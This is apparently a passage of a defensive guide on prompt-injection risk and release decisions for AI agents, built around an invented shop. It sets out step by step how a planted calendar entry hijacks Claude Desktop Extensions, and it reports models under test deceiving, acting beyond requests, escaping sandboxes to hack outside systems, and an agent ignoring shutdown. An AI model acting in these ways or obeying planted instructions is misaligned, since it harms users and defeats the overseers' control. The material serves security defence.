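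Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to systems in which one agent gives tasks to several others. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with protected messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
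| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In every attack that got past CaMeL in the middle column, one agent copied text from an untrusted source into its message to another agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted instruction. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately. A shop that splits its agent into, say, a database agent and an email agent would need to do the same.

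Zero successes in 949 cases is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4 percent. The researchers also ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so the results show what separating the two models achieves by itself.

CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On a second benchmark, of multi-step professional tasks, it reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Protecting the messages between agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences, but it also caused the largest loss of ordinary work on four of five models. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than filters and prompt-based defences. If the loss keeps shrinking as models get stronger, CaMeL will become easier to justify, but for now it suits agents with a small set of predictable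 tasks.

Researchers have also found limits in CaMeL's design. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL has no formal proof that its tags catch every flow of data, and gives examples of flows they miss. Foerster and colleagues applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planning model must plan in advance for every pop-up and failed click. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. A fake cookie notice could still steer the agent to an attacker's website.

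*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any tool runs. Ordinary CaMeL checks each tool call when it happens, so a long task can fail at the last step. The shop could use the earlier check to enforce a rule such as "no refund until the courier's status has come back". If a plan breaks the rule, the software shows the planning model where it did so, and the model tries again. The check may reject some safe plans because it simplifies how loops run.

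Google says Chrome uses a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which draws partly on CaMeL, to check the browser agent's planned actions. But Chrome's planning model still reads web pages, so an injection can reach it, which makes this a weaker defence than CaMeL. SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* lists other protections, including user confirmations and more isolation between websites.

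### Meta's Rule of Two

A team can check a design for this kind of risk in a few minutes. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and allows an agent to have at most two of them in one session without supervision:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes things or communicates with the outside.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, which Meta credits, but property C also includes actions such as deleting a file. An agent that needs all three properties must have human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

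The shop's agent has all three. The table shows what it would take to remove each property.

| Remove | Change to the agent | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads only emails from trusted senders | Nearly everything, since its job is to answer strangers |
| B | It has no access to customer records, files or payments | It can explain the returns policy but can't find a parcel |
| C | It drafts replies and refunds, and employees send them | Staff time |

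Removing C is the only realistic choice of the three, but checking every reply would take a full working day. Meta's example is a travel assistant that asks its user to confirm each booking. This works because the user has a reason to stop a false booking. A stranger who writes to the shop has no such reason, so an employee has to confirm instead.

A cheaper design would let the agent reply on its own, but only to the address on an order and only with data from that order. It would require employees to approve refunds and remove the deletion tool. The agent would still have all three properties in a reduced form. But it would arguably satisfy Meta's rule if ordinary software enforced the limits on recipients and records, because such enforcement is a reliable means of validation.

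Passing the check doesn't make an agent safe. Meta accepts an internal coding agent that has properties B and C, provided it reads only trusted material. But Meta warns that its rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, and the agent that wiped PocketOS's database did so without any outside attacker. The rule doesn't cover illegal content either, so the fitting-room tool could pass because it needs no private records and shows each picture only to the person who asked for it.

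### Closing one path or the whole class

A fix may stop only the attack that the tester demonstrated. To stop the whole class of attacks, it has to remove something that every attack in the class needs. For the shop, blocking emails that contain white text stops one method, while preventing the agent from opening any record but the sender's own stops most of the class.

Repairs that close only particular paths can leave others open, as happened with Copilot and Agentforce. After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in 2025, researchers demonstrated four more leaks from Copilot in 2026, two through Bing images. Salesforce restricted where its agents could send output after ForcedLeak, but SalesBleed used the same web form to reach the agent and a different route to send data out. As far as the public accounts show, the agents continued to read strangers' text alongside private records, so after each repair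 an attacker could still look for another way to extract the data.

Researchers tend to return to products that others have already broken, so the repeated leaks partly reflect how much attention these products get. Closing a path is also worthwhile because it stops a known attack quickly, and Copilot would be much less useful if it couldn't read emails from outside the company. But the repeated leaks show that a retest in which the original attack fails is poor evidence that a product no longer leaks.

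A team can tell which kind of fix it has by trying to describe it without mentioning the attack. "The email tool sends only to the address on the order" passes this test because it applies whatever the stranger writes. Nagaraja and Bahsi suggest placing defences at choke points, the parts of a system that many attacks have to pass through. In their study of a healthcare assistant, many different threats followed a few main routes. The shop's email tool is a choke point for any leak by message, but not for a leak through an image in an employee's draft.

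The Claude for Chrome flaw shows how the two kinds of fix can work together. The extension had nine built-in tasks that started when the user clicked, and Constantin reports that it never checked whether a click was real. Adding that check would close that path, and turning off "Act without asking" would limit the damage from other ways of triggering the tasks. The shop should likewise block the stranger's known email at once, then close off that whole class of attack before it calls the finding fixed.

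### When the agent's abilities drive the score

OWASP advises restricting the agent when the AIVSS uplift far exceeds the CVSS score, because patching the flaw alone would barely change the result.

In the example whose score rises from 2.1 to 7.1, a patch that lowered the CVSS score to 1.0 would still leave a final score of 6.7. Cutting the factor sum from 6.5 to 3.5 instead, for instance by requiring approval and removing tools, would lower the final score to 4.8.

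The formula exaggerates the point, since it would still give 6.3 if the patch removed the flaw completely. The advice is still sound for prompt injection, because developers can remove a tool but can't fully patch a model against these attacks.

The advice also applies more widely than OWASP's test suggests. Restricting the agent is the right fix for the shop's leak too, although a CVSS score of 8.7 and an uplift of only 0.63 seem to indicate that the flaw is the main problem. The CVSS score is high because the agent can open every customer's record. Restricting the agent would lower both parts of the score.

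### Retesting the repair

A retest should show that the attack has stopped and that the agent still does its job. It needs five steps:

1. Run the original attack on the old version and then on the repaired one. If it fails on both, something else has changed, and the test reveals nothing about the repair.
2. Try variants with other wording, other entry points, other tools and other ways out.
3. Ask someone who didn't write the fix to attack it. The person who wrote it will tend to test the cases they already thought of.
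4. Run a set of normal tasks and compare the results with those from before the repair.
5. Save the attacks and the normal tasks, and run them again on every later version.

The number of failed attack attempts needed to confirm a fix depends on how often the attack worked before. When retesting for illegal content, the tester should use the same lawful stand-ins as in the first test.

The variants should include vague tasks, because a retest that used only precise requests would make the repair look better than it is. Ma and colleagues sorted users' requests by how much they left to outside text. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5 percent of the time when the agent had to read the text to learn what to do, as with "do everything on my to-do list", and 63.9 and 43.3 percent of the time for the two more precise kinds of request. The shop's agent handles vague tasks,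 since what it does next depends on each customer's email.

Normal tasks matter because a fix can succeed by making the agent useless. With DRIFT, another defence in the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.6 percent of normal tasks, down from 70.2 percent. At 1,000 emails a day, a drop of that size would leave the shop's staff with about 250 more to answer, and they might well switch the defence off.

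The tester should also record which control stopped each attack. If a filter caught every email, the new limit on recipients is still untested. OpenAI recommends keeping evidence of both what the agent attempted and what happened, so the team can distinguish unsafe attempts that a control blocked from unauthorised actions that went through.

Changes to tools also call for a new test. An update may give a read-only connector the ability to change data, so OpenAI advises keeping new actions switched off until someone has reviewed them. OWASP also lists newly discovered kinds of attack as a reason to reassess, and warns that individually safe tools can be dangerous when combined.

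### How often teams fix these findings

The best available figures come from Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), produced with Cobalt, a company that sells security tests. The report covers more than 16,500 Cobalt tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Organisations had fixed 38 percent of the high-risk findings in AI and language model tests, which was up from 21 percent a year earlier but the lowest rate for any type of test. The typical organisation fixed 86 percent of its high-risk findings of all kinds.

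Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of findings and the other describes a typical organisation. Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* has a closer comparison for the previous year, when companies had fixed 69 percent of all serious findings but only 21 percent of those in generative AI. A gap this wide probably isn't due only to differences in definitions.

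Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports that 32 percent of findings from AI tests were high-risk, compared with 12 percent of findings overall. Cobalt's own testers found these flaws, and the company benefits if customers think AI systems are dangerous and need more testing. That interest is less likely to bias the fix rates than the severity ratings, but the fix rates still depend on customers reporting repairs to Cobalt or paying for a retest.

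"High-risk" is also broader than critical, so the rate for critical findings alone could be higher. Some AI findings may be too recent to have been fixed, but a likelier reason for much of the gap is that many AI flaws have no patch, so the customer has to redesign the agent or wait for the model's developer to fix the flaw. The figures don't separate repairs that blocked a whole class of attacks from those that blocked only the attack the tester reported.

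Managers may not know how slow their own teams are. In a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners for the same report, 57 percent of top executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15 percent of practitioners agreed. The slowest tenth of organisations took 249 days to fix half of their high-risk findings, while the fastest took 10 days.

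## Deciding whether the system may be released

In Cobalt's tests, organisations had fixed only 38 percent of the high-risk findings in their AI systems, so a system being considered for release will often have a known weakness. Microsoft has allowed exceptions to its own version of the rule "fix before deployment" since at least 2010.

### From bug bars to AI

Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security steps for building software, mandatory in 2004. Microsoft's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* required a team independent of the developers to conduct a Final Security Review before release. It reports that outsiders found far fewer vulnerabilities in software that had gone through the SDL.

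Microsoft (2010) describes the "bug bar", a severity threshold for a whole project, such as no known critical or important vulnerabilities at release. The project team negotiates the bar at the start, a security adviser from outside the team approves it, and nobody should ever relax it afterwards. Setting the bar early helps because nobody yet knows which finding will threaten the launch date.

The same document gives the Final Security Review three possible outcomes. The software can pass, or it can pass with exceptions, in which case the team logs the problems it can't solve and corrects them in the next version. If the adviser and the team can't agree, the adviser can't approve the release, and the team has to meet the requirements or ask senior executives, who can allow the release even if the requirements aren't met.

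Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) extended the bug bar to machine learning in a supplement, and Microsoft (2026) has since announced that it is expanding the SDL to cover AI-specific risks. Meanwhile, the example has become less strict. Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* requires teams to fix critical and important vulnerabilities within a set time but doesn't mention the release date. This suits online services that change every week, but a team could comply fully and still release a product with a critical finding.

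Microsoft still requires its developers to fix problems found by automated security tools before a new build can be approved. Those tools mostly look for problems such as passwords left in the code. They are unlikely to detect that one email in fifty can cause the shop's agent to send out its customer list.

### A flat ban or a committee

For agents, OWASP proposes release gates run by committees. A senior board decides which kinds of agent the company allows, where they may run and which controls they need. A separate committee of security, privacy and engineering staff classifies each agent as high, moderate or low risk, using AIVSS scores and its own judgement. A high-risk agent gets deeper testing and may need approval from the board or a small release committee, which can accept the risk. OWASP's description of the gates doesn't set a score at which a release must stop or a time limit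 on accepting a risk.

A flat ban on release holds up better under deadline pressure because nobody making the decision can waive it. But the pressure then shifts to the severity rating. The shop's leak scores 9.3 or 8.2 under CVSS depending on how the scorer treats scope, and a team that would miss its launch at 9.3 has a strong incentive to accept the argument for 8.2.

If a committee decides on releases, the team can admit that a finding is critical and still ask to release. This makes ratings more honest, but the committee may approve every request, especially if its members work for the person who wants the launch. The committee is also accepting a risk that falls mostly on other people, such as the shop's 200,000 customers, who would not be in the meeting.

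A ban on release with exceptions that are hard to get seems most workable. Microsoft's current process is a good model. A team that wants an exception must write down why it needs one, how it will reduce the risk in the meantime, how it plans to fix the problem and when the exception expires. More serious risks go to more senior managers, and an exception that expires before the repair is finished needs new approval. For some findings, no manager should be able to approve an exception, for example if the shop's fitting-room tool could produce sexual images of children.

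OWASP's board has seats for at least seven senior people, including a general counsel and a privacy officer, and a small company may employ none of them. Its owner and an outside tester could decide on the release instead, as long as the tester is free to reject it.

### What the law requires

No general law in the EU, the UK or the US bans a release because somebody has rated a finding critical, but several laws create duties that affect the decision. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

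| Law | Who must comply | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, product rules | Makers of software and devices sold in the EU | Supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities | Applies from 11 December 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | The same makers | Report a vulnerability that attackers are using, with a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
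| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring or credit scoring | Make systems resistant to attack; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Test and secure the model; report serious incidents without undue delay | Applies since August 2025; Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
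| GDPR and UK GDPR, Article 32 | Anyone who handles personal data | Keep the data secure to a level appropriate to the risk | In force |
| UK product security law | Makers of consumer devices that connect to a network | Publish a contact for reporting flaws and say how long updates will last | In force since April 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |

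The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to making the release rule law, and it is stricter in one respect. Even a medium flaw can count, because the Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical conditions, whatever its severity tier. The duty depends on the maker's own risk assessment, which leaves some room for argument. It is also unclear how regulators will apply the Act to a model that attackers can still occasionally fool after every reasonable precaution.

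The Act's reporting duty already covers products that went on sale before it started. A tester's finding doesn't trigger it, because the maker only has to report a weakness when there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used it. The maker must then also inform the affected users.

Most of these obligations wouldn't apply to the shop. It runs the agent for itself and doesn't sell it, so the Cyber Resilience Act would apply to the supplier of any software it installs. Answering questions about parcels isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act either. The GDPR matters most to the shop. If a tester had extracted the entire customer list and the shop released the agent anyway, it would struggle to argue that its security was appropriate, as Article 32 requires. For leaks of personal data, Article 32 is therefore almost a ban on release, although the regulator would usually enforce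 it only after something had gone wrong.

The US has no general federal equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and in 2022 it warned that it might pursue companies that failed to fix a well-known flaw in Log4j, a logging program. California's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an ordinary leak of customer records wouldn't qualify.

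Everything else in the release process is voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes it binding. This includes OWASP's gates, Microsoft's bug bar, NIST's frameworks for secure software and AI risk, and the UK government's 2025 code of practice on the cyber security of AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way for a developer to show that it meets the AI Act. A customer can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a contract, which may be the most effective legal protection available to a small shop buying an agent.

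### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex in October, but dropped the plan after its researchers raised safety concerns. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

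This was closer to the accidents in which agents deleted databases while trying to finish a task than to a typical security finding, because nobody had attacked the model. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help. That would have made the fault more dangerous, since people leave such a model alone for longer.

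The case shows that a release requirement can be enforced despite a planned launch date. Enforcing it was probably easier because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and already had a strong product to sell. It is much harder to tell whether the requirement is set at the right level. The public learned about this model from a newspaper, and outsiders don't know how many other models narrowly met the requirement.

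A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions, despite its Critical level of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse. Users of ChatGPT or Codex might then have to review the flagged action, while a task running through the API would stop.

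The two decisions are easier to reconcile than they look. A company can limit misuse of a dangerous skill by controlling who has access to it, but access controls do little when a model deceives its own users, because every customer who gets the model also gets the fault.

### When the tests do the harm

A release decision comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm, because a system can cause them during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the models planned and carried out the attack autonomously. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) places it among a series of cyber incidents reported by every major AI lab. Reuters reported in December that the European Commission planned to investigate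 OpenAI and Anthropic after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, so the Commission may have to show that the exemption doesn't cover tests that reach outside systems.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. It also kept a significant number of other internal jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure environments. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that a model has to pass before its own staff can use it. According to Axios, Anthropic says its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that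 might require a pause like OpenAI's.

OpenAI's earlier gate seems sensible for any agent with real tools. The shop doesn't need an alignment evaluation, but before the first test, somebody should try to reach the live mail server, the real payment system and the open internet from the test copy. Testing should start only if all three attempts fail.

### Claude Desktop Extensions: a fix declined

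Claude Desktop Extensions connect Anthropic's Claude app to other programs on a user's computer. In February 2026, the security company LayerX reported that an attacker could use them to take over the computer through a calendar entry. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* explains how it worked:

1. The attacker puts an event in the victim's Google Calendar, with instructions to download and run a program.
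2. The victim asks Claude to check the latest events and take care of them.
3. Claude reads the event through one extension and passes the instructions to another, which can run commands.
4. The program runs with the user's full privileges, because nothing isolates the extensions from the rest of the computer.

The researchers did not hide or disguise the instructions. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users.

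LayerX, which found the flaw, gave it a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum. LayerX reached that score by assuming that asking Claude to look at the calendar doesn't count as user interaction. If it does count, the score under version 3.1 is 9.6, which is still critical. The attack needs a particular combination of extensions, but this doesn't lower the score, because CVSS scorers are supposed to assume that the vulnerable set-up is in place. The combination affects how many people are exposed, which the score doesn't measure.

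Anthropic declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, saying it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The company reasoned that the extensions are a tool for developers working on their own machines, and that users choose which ones to install and what to permit. A spokesperson added that the victim must have allowed the tools to run without asking first, and advised users to be as careful with extensions as with other third-party software.

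Anthropic is right that a person who installs a program that can run any command has taken on some risk, and that the company can't guarantee the safety of every combination of tools. But few users who let Claude run commands would realise that they had also let anyone who can send them a calendar invitation choose those commands.

LayerX also overstates its case when it argues that calendar data should never reach such a tool without explicit consent because no legitimate use requires it. Someone might put "run the monthly backup" in their own calendar and expect Claude to do it. It is hard to tell that entry from one written by a stranger, and the shop has the same problem with its email.

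Anthropic had acted differently three months earlier, in November 2025, when researchers at Koi reported that three extensions passed unchecked text to the computer as commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic fully fixed them. Those were ordinary coding mistakes that a patch could correct. Fixing the flaw LayerX reported would have meant limiting Claude's ability to combine tools, which is much of the reason people install the extensions.

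CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) found that even Anthropic didn't dispute the facts LayerX had published. People disagreed instead, it reported, over whether AI companies should ship secure products or customers should change the settings. TechRadar's *Claude desktop extension can be hijacked to send out malware* described the flaw as apparently unresolved, and no later fix seems to have been announced. LayerX advised people not to use such connectors on systems where security matters.

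Declining to fix a flaw can be a legitimate acceptance of risk. But Anthropic's decision had no public expiry date or plan, and the users who bore the risk may never have heard of it. Anthropic could have taken a middle course, such as warning anyone who installs a tool that reads strangers' text alongside one that runs commands. The Cyber Resilience Act may make this kind of decision harder from December 2027, because the extensions are software that people install and the company now knows about the weakness.

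### What suppliers promise to fix

A shop that buys its agent needs to know in advance whether the supplier would treat such a report as describing a flaw. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. These policies set out how outsiders can report vulnerabilities and which ones the company will consider. They found that 36 percent of the companies had no channel for reports, and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks.

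Policies that did address AI most often covered problems that resemble ordinary security flaws. Prompt injection was in scope 71 percent of the time, harmful output 45 percent and jailbreaking 27 percent. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents linked to the same companies. Most of the incidents concerned unsafe content, which the policies often exclude. The policies may have improved since, but a buyer can check a supplier's current policy in a few minutes.

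If the supplier excludes prompt injection, the shop should assume that no fix will come when it decides whether to release the system. It can ask for a better promise in the contract, such as a deadline for responding to critical findings. It can also choose a product that lets it restrict the tools itself.

### Would the rule forbid every useful agent?

David C argues that nobody can fully stop prompt injection. One objection is that if every agent can be fooled and a critical finding blocks release, no agent that reads outside text could ever be released. The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* uses the Claude case to argue that security and usefulness compete directly.

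The usual reply is that the rule applies only to critical findings, and "this model can be fooled" is not one. A tester must show a path from the attacker to serious harm in a particular system. In the shop, that path runs from a stranger's email through the customer table to an outside address. If the agent can open only the sender's own record and write only to the address on the order, the path is gone, even if the model still obeys every hidden instruction. The worst a stranger could do through email is make the agent send a customer a strange message about their own parcel. That would be embarrassing, but the shop could still release the agent.

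This reply works well for agents with narrow jobs. It is much less convincing for a general assistant that reads the web, opens its user's files and runs commands, because the product depends on those abilities. Contestants in Gray Swan's competition hijacked every model they attacked, so a determined tester will probably find a critical attack path in most such assistants. Developers release them anyway, so the rule doesn't work as a ban for these products. It would be more honest to record each release as an acceptance of risk.

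Relying on demonstrated paths also rewards teams that don't look very hard. A company that runs 3,000 tests may have several critical findings that it would have missed with ten. The rule therefore needs to include a minimum amount of testing. For example, the shop could require somebody who didn't build the agent to finish several hundred tests, using many different wordings, before release.

A leak that succeeds only once in 10,000 emails is still critical under the rule. Delaying a useful product for such a rare leak may seem excessive, but the exception process can deal with this better than the rating can. If the shop has an alarm that would stop the attack after a few records, a manager could reasonably accept the risk for a short time. The finding would keep its tier, so the manager would know how serious the accepted risk was.

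### Systems already in use

When a tester finds a critical weakness after the release, the shop has to decide what to switch off. An attacker could copy the whole customer table overnight, so an alarm on Friday evening is of little use if nobody responds until Monday.

The shop should therefore be able to disable each tool separately, and should practise this before launch. Switching off the agent's outgoing email would stop the leak by message, and the agent could still draft replies for staff to send. The shop would also have to remove outside images and links from those drafts.

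The switch has to work from outside the agent. OWASP gives the example of a trading agent that ignores shutdown commands and keeps making risky trades until staff disconnect it from the network. Revoking the email tool's key is more reliable than instructing the agent to stop sending email.

It helps to set one deadline for containing the problem and a later one for repairing it. The shop might allow four hours to disable the tool and 30 days to fix it, with the tool staying off until the repair passes its retest. If the repair is late, the delay takes up staff time, but customers' data stays safe. Without containment, customers can be exposed for as long as the repair takes, which was three months or more for the slower Copilot leaks.

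Whether to tell users before there is a fix depends largely on what they can do to protect themselves. Users of Claude Desktop Extensions could remove the risky ones, so they benefited from an early warning even though attackers could read it as well. The shop's customers can't protect themselves from a weakness in its support agent, so announcing it before the repair would mainly help attackers. It makes sense to wait unless there are signs in the logs that somebody's data has already leaked. In that case the GDPR's rules on notice apply, and the shop can't wait for the repair.

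A supplier may also change the model after the product has passed its release review. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Microsoft believes agents need more continuous oversight than a single review before release. Microsoft's RAMPART tool turns red-team findings into tests developers can repeat. The shop could simply rerun its saved attacks once a month, even if it has changed nothing itself.

### A release record for the shop

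The record below covers two findings in the shop's agent. The shop, names and results are all invented. The shop has fixed the leak but only reduced the refund problem, and it wants to release the agent with the remaining risk.

| Line | Customer list | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A stranger's email made the agent send out marker records; 52 successes in 100 tries | A stranger's email made the agent pay test money into any bank account; up to £48,000 in one night |
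| Rating | Critical under the written rule; CVSS 3.1 score of 9.3, or 8.2 if scope is unchanged | Critical under the shop's own limit for losses |
| Fix | The agent opens only the sender's record and writes only to the address on the order; the shop's software removes outside links and images | The payment software refunds only the original card, up to £100 each and £500 a day; an employee approves each refund |
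| Retest | No leaks in 1,000 tries over 50 wordings; the tool also refused every other address when the tester called it directly | In 300 tries, 12 false requests reached the employee, who approved one |
| Effect on normal work | The agent completes 93 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 95 | About 40 minutes of staff time a day |
| Remaining risk | The model still obeys some hidden instructions and may send a customer a wrong answer; low | A dishonest customer may get a refund and keep the goods; medium |
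| Decision | Release | Release, with the risk accepted |
| Decided by | Maya Lind, managing director, on the advice of an outside tester | Tom Reyes, finance director, on the advice of the same tester |
| Expires | 5 June 2027, or when the model, tools or instructions change | 5 March 2027, or when any of these change |

The direct call to the email tool is the strongest evidence in the first column. If the tool rejects every address except the one on the order, nothing a stranger writes can make it send email to another address.

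The names are included because a committee can accept a risk without any member feeling responsible. Reyes also needs the authority to refuse the release, because his signature means little without it.

The shop should set the refund tool to switch off on 5 March unless somebody renews the acceptance. Otherwise the date will probably pass unnoticed, and a temporary exception will become permanent. The date also limits the loss Reyes is accepting. If employees approved every false request, the shop could lose £500 a day for 90 days, or £45,000, and he should see that figure before he signs.
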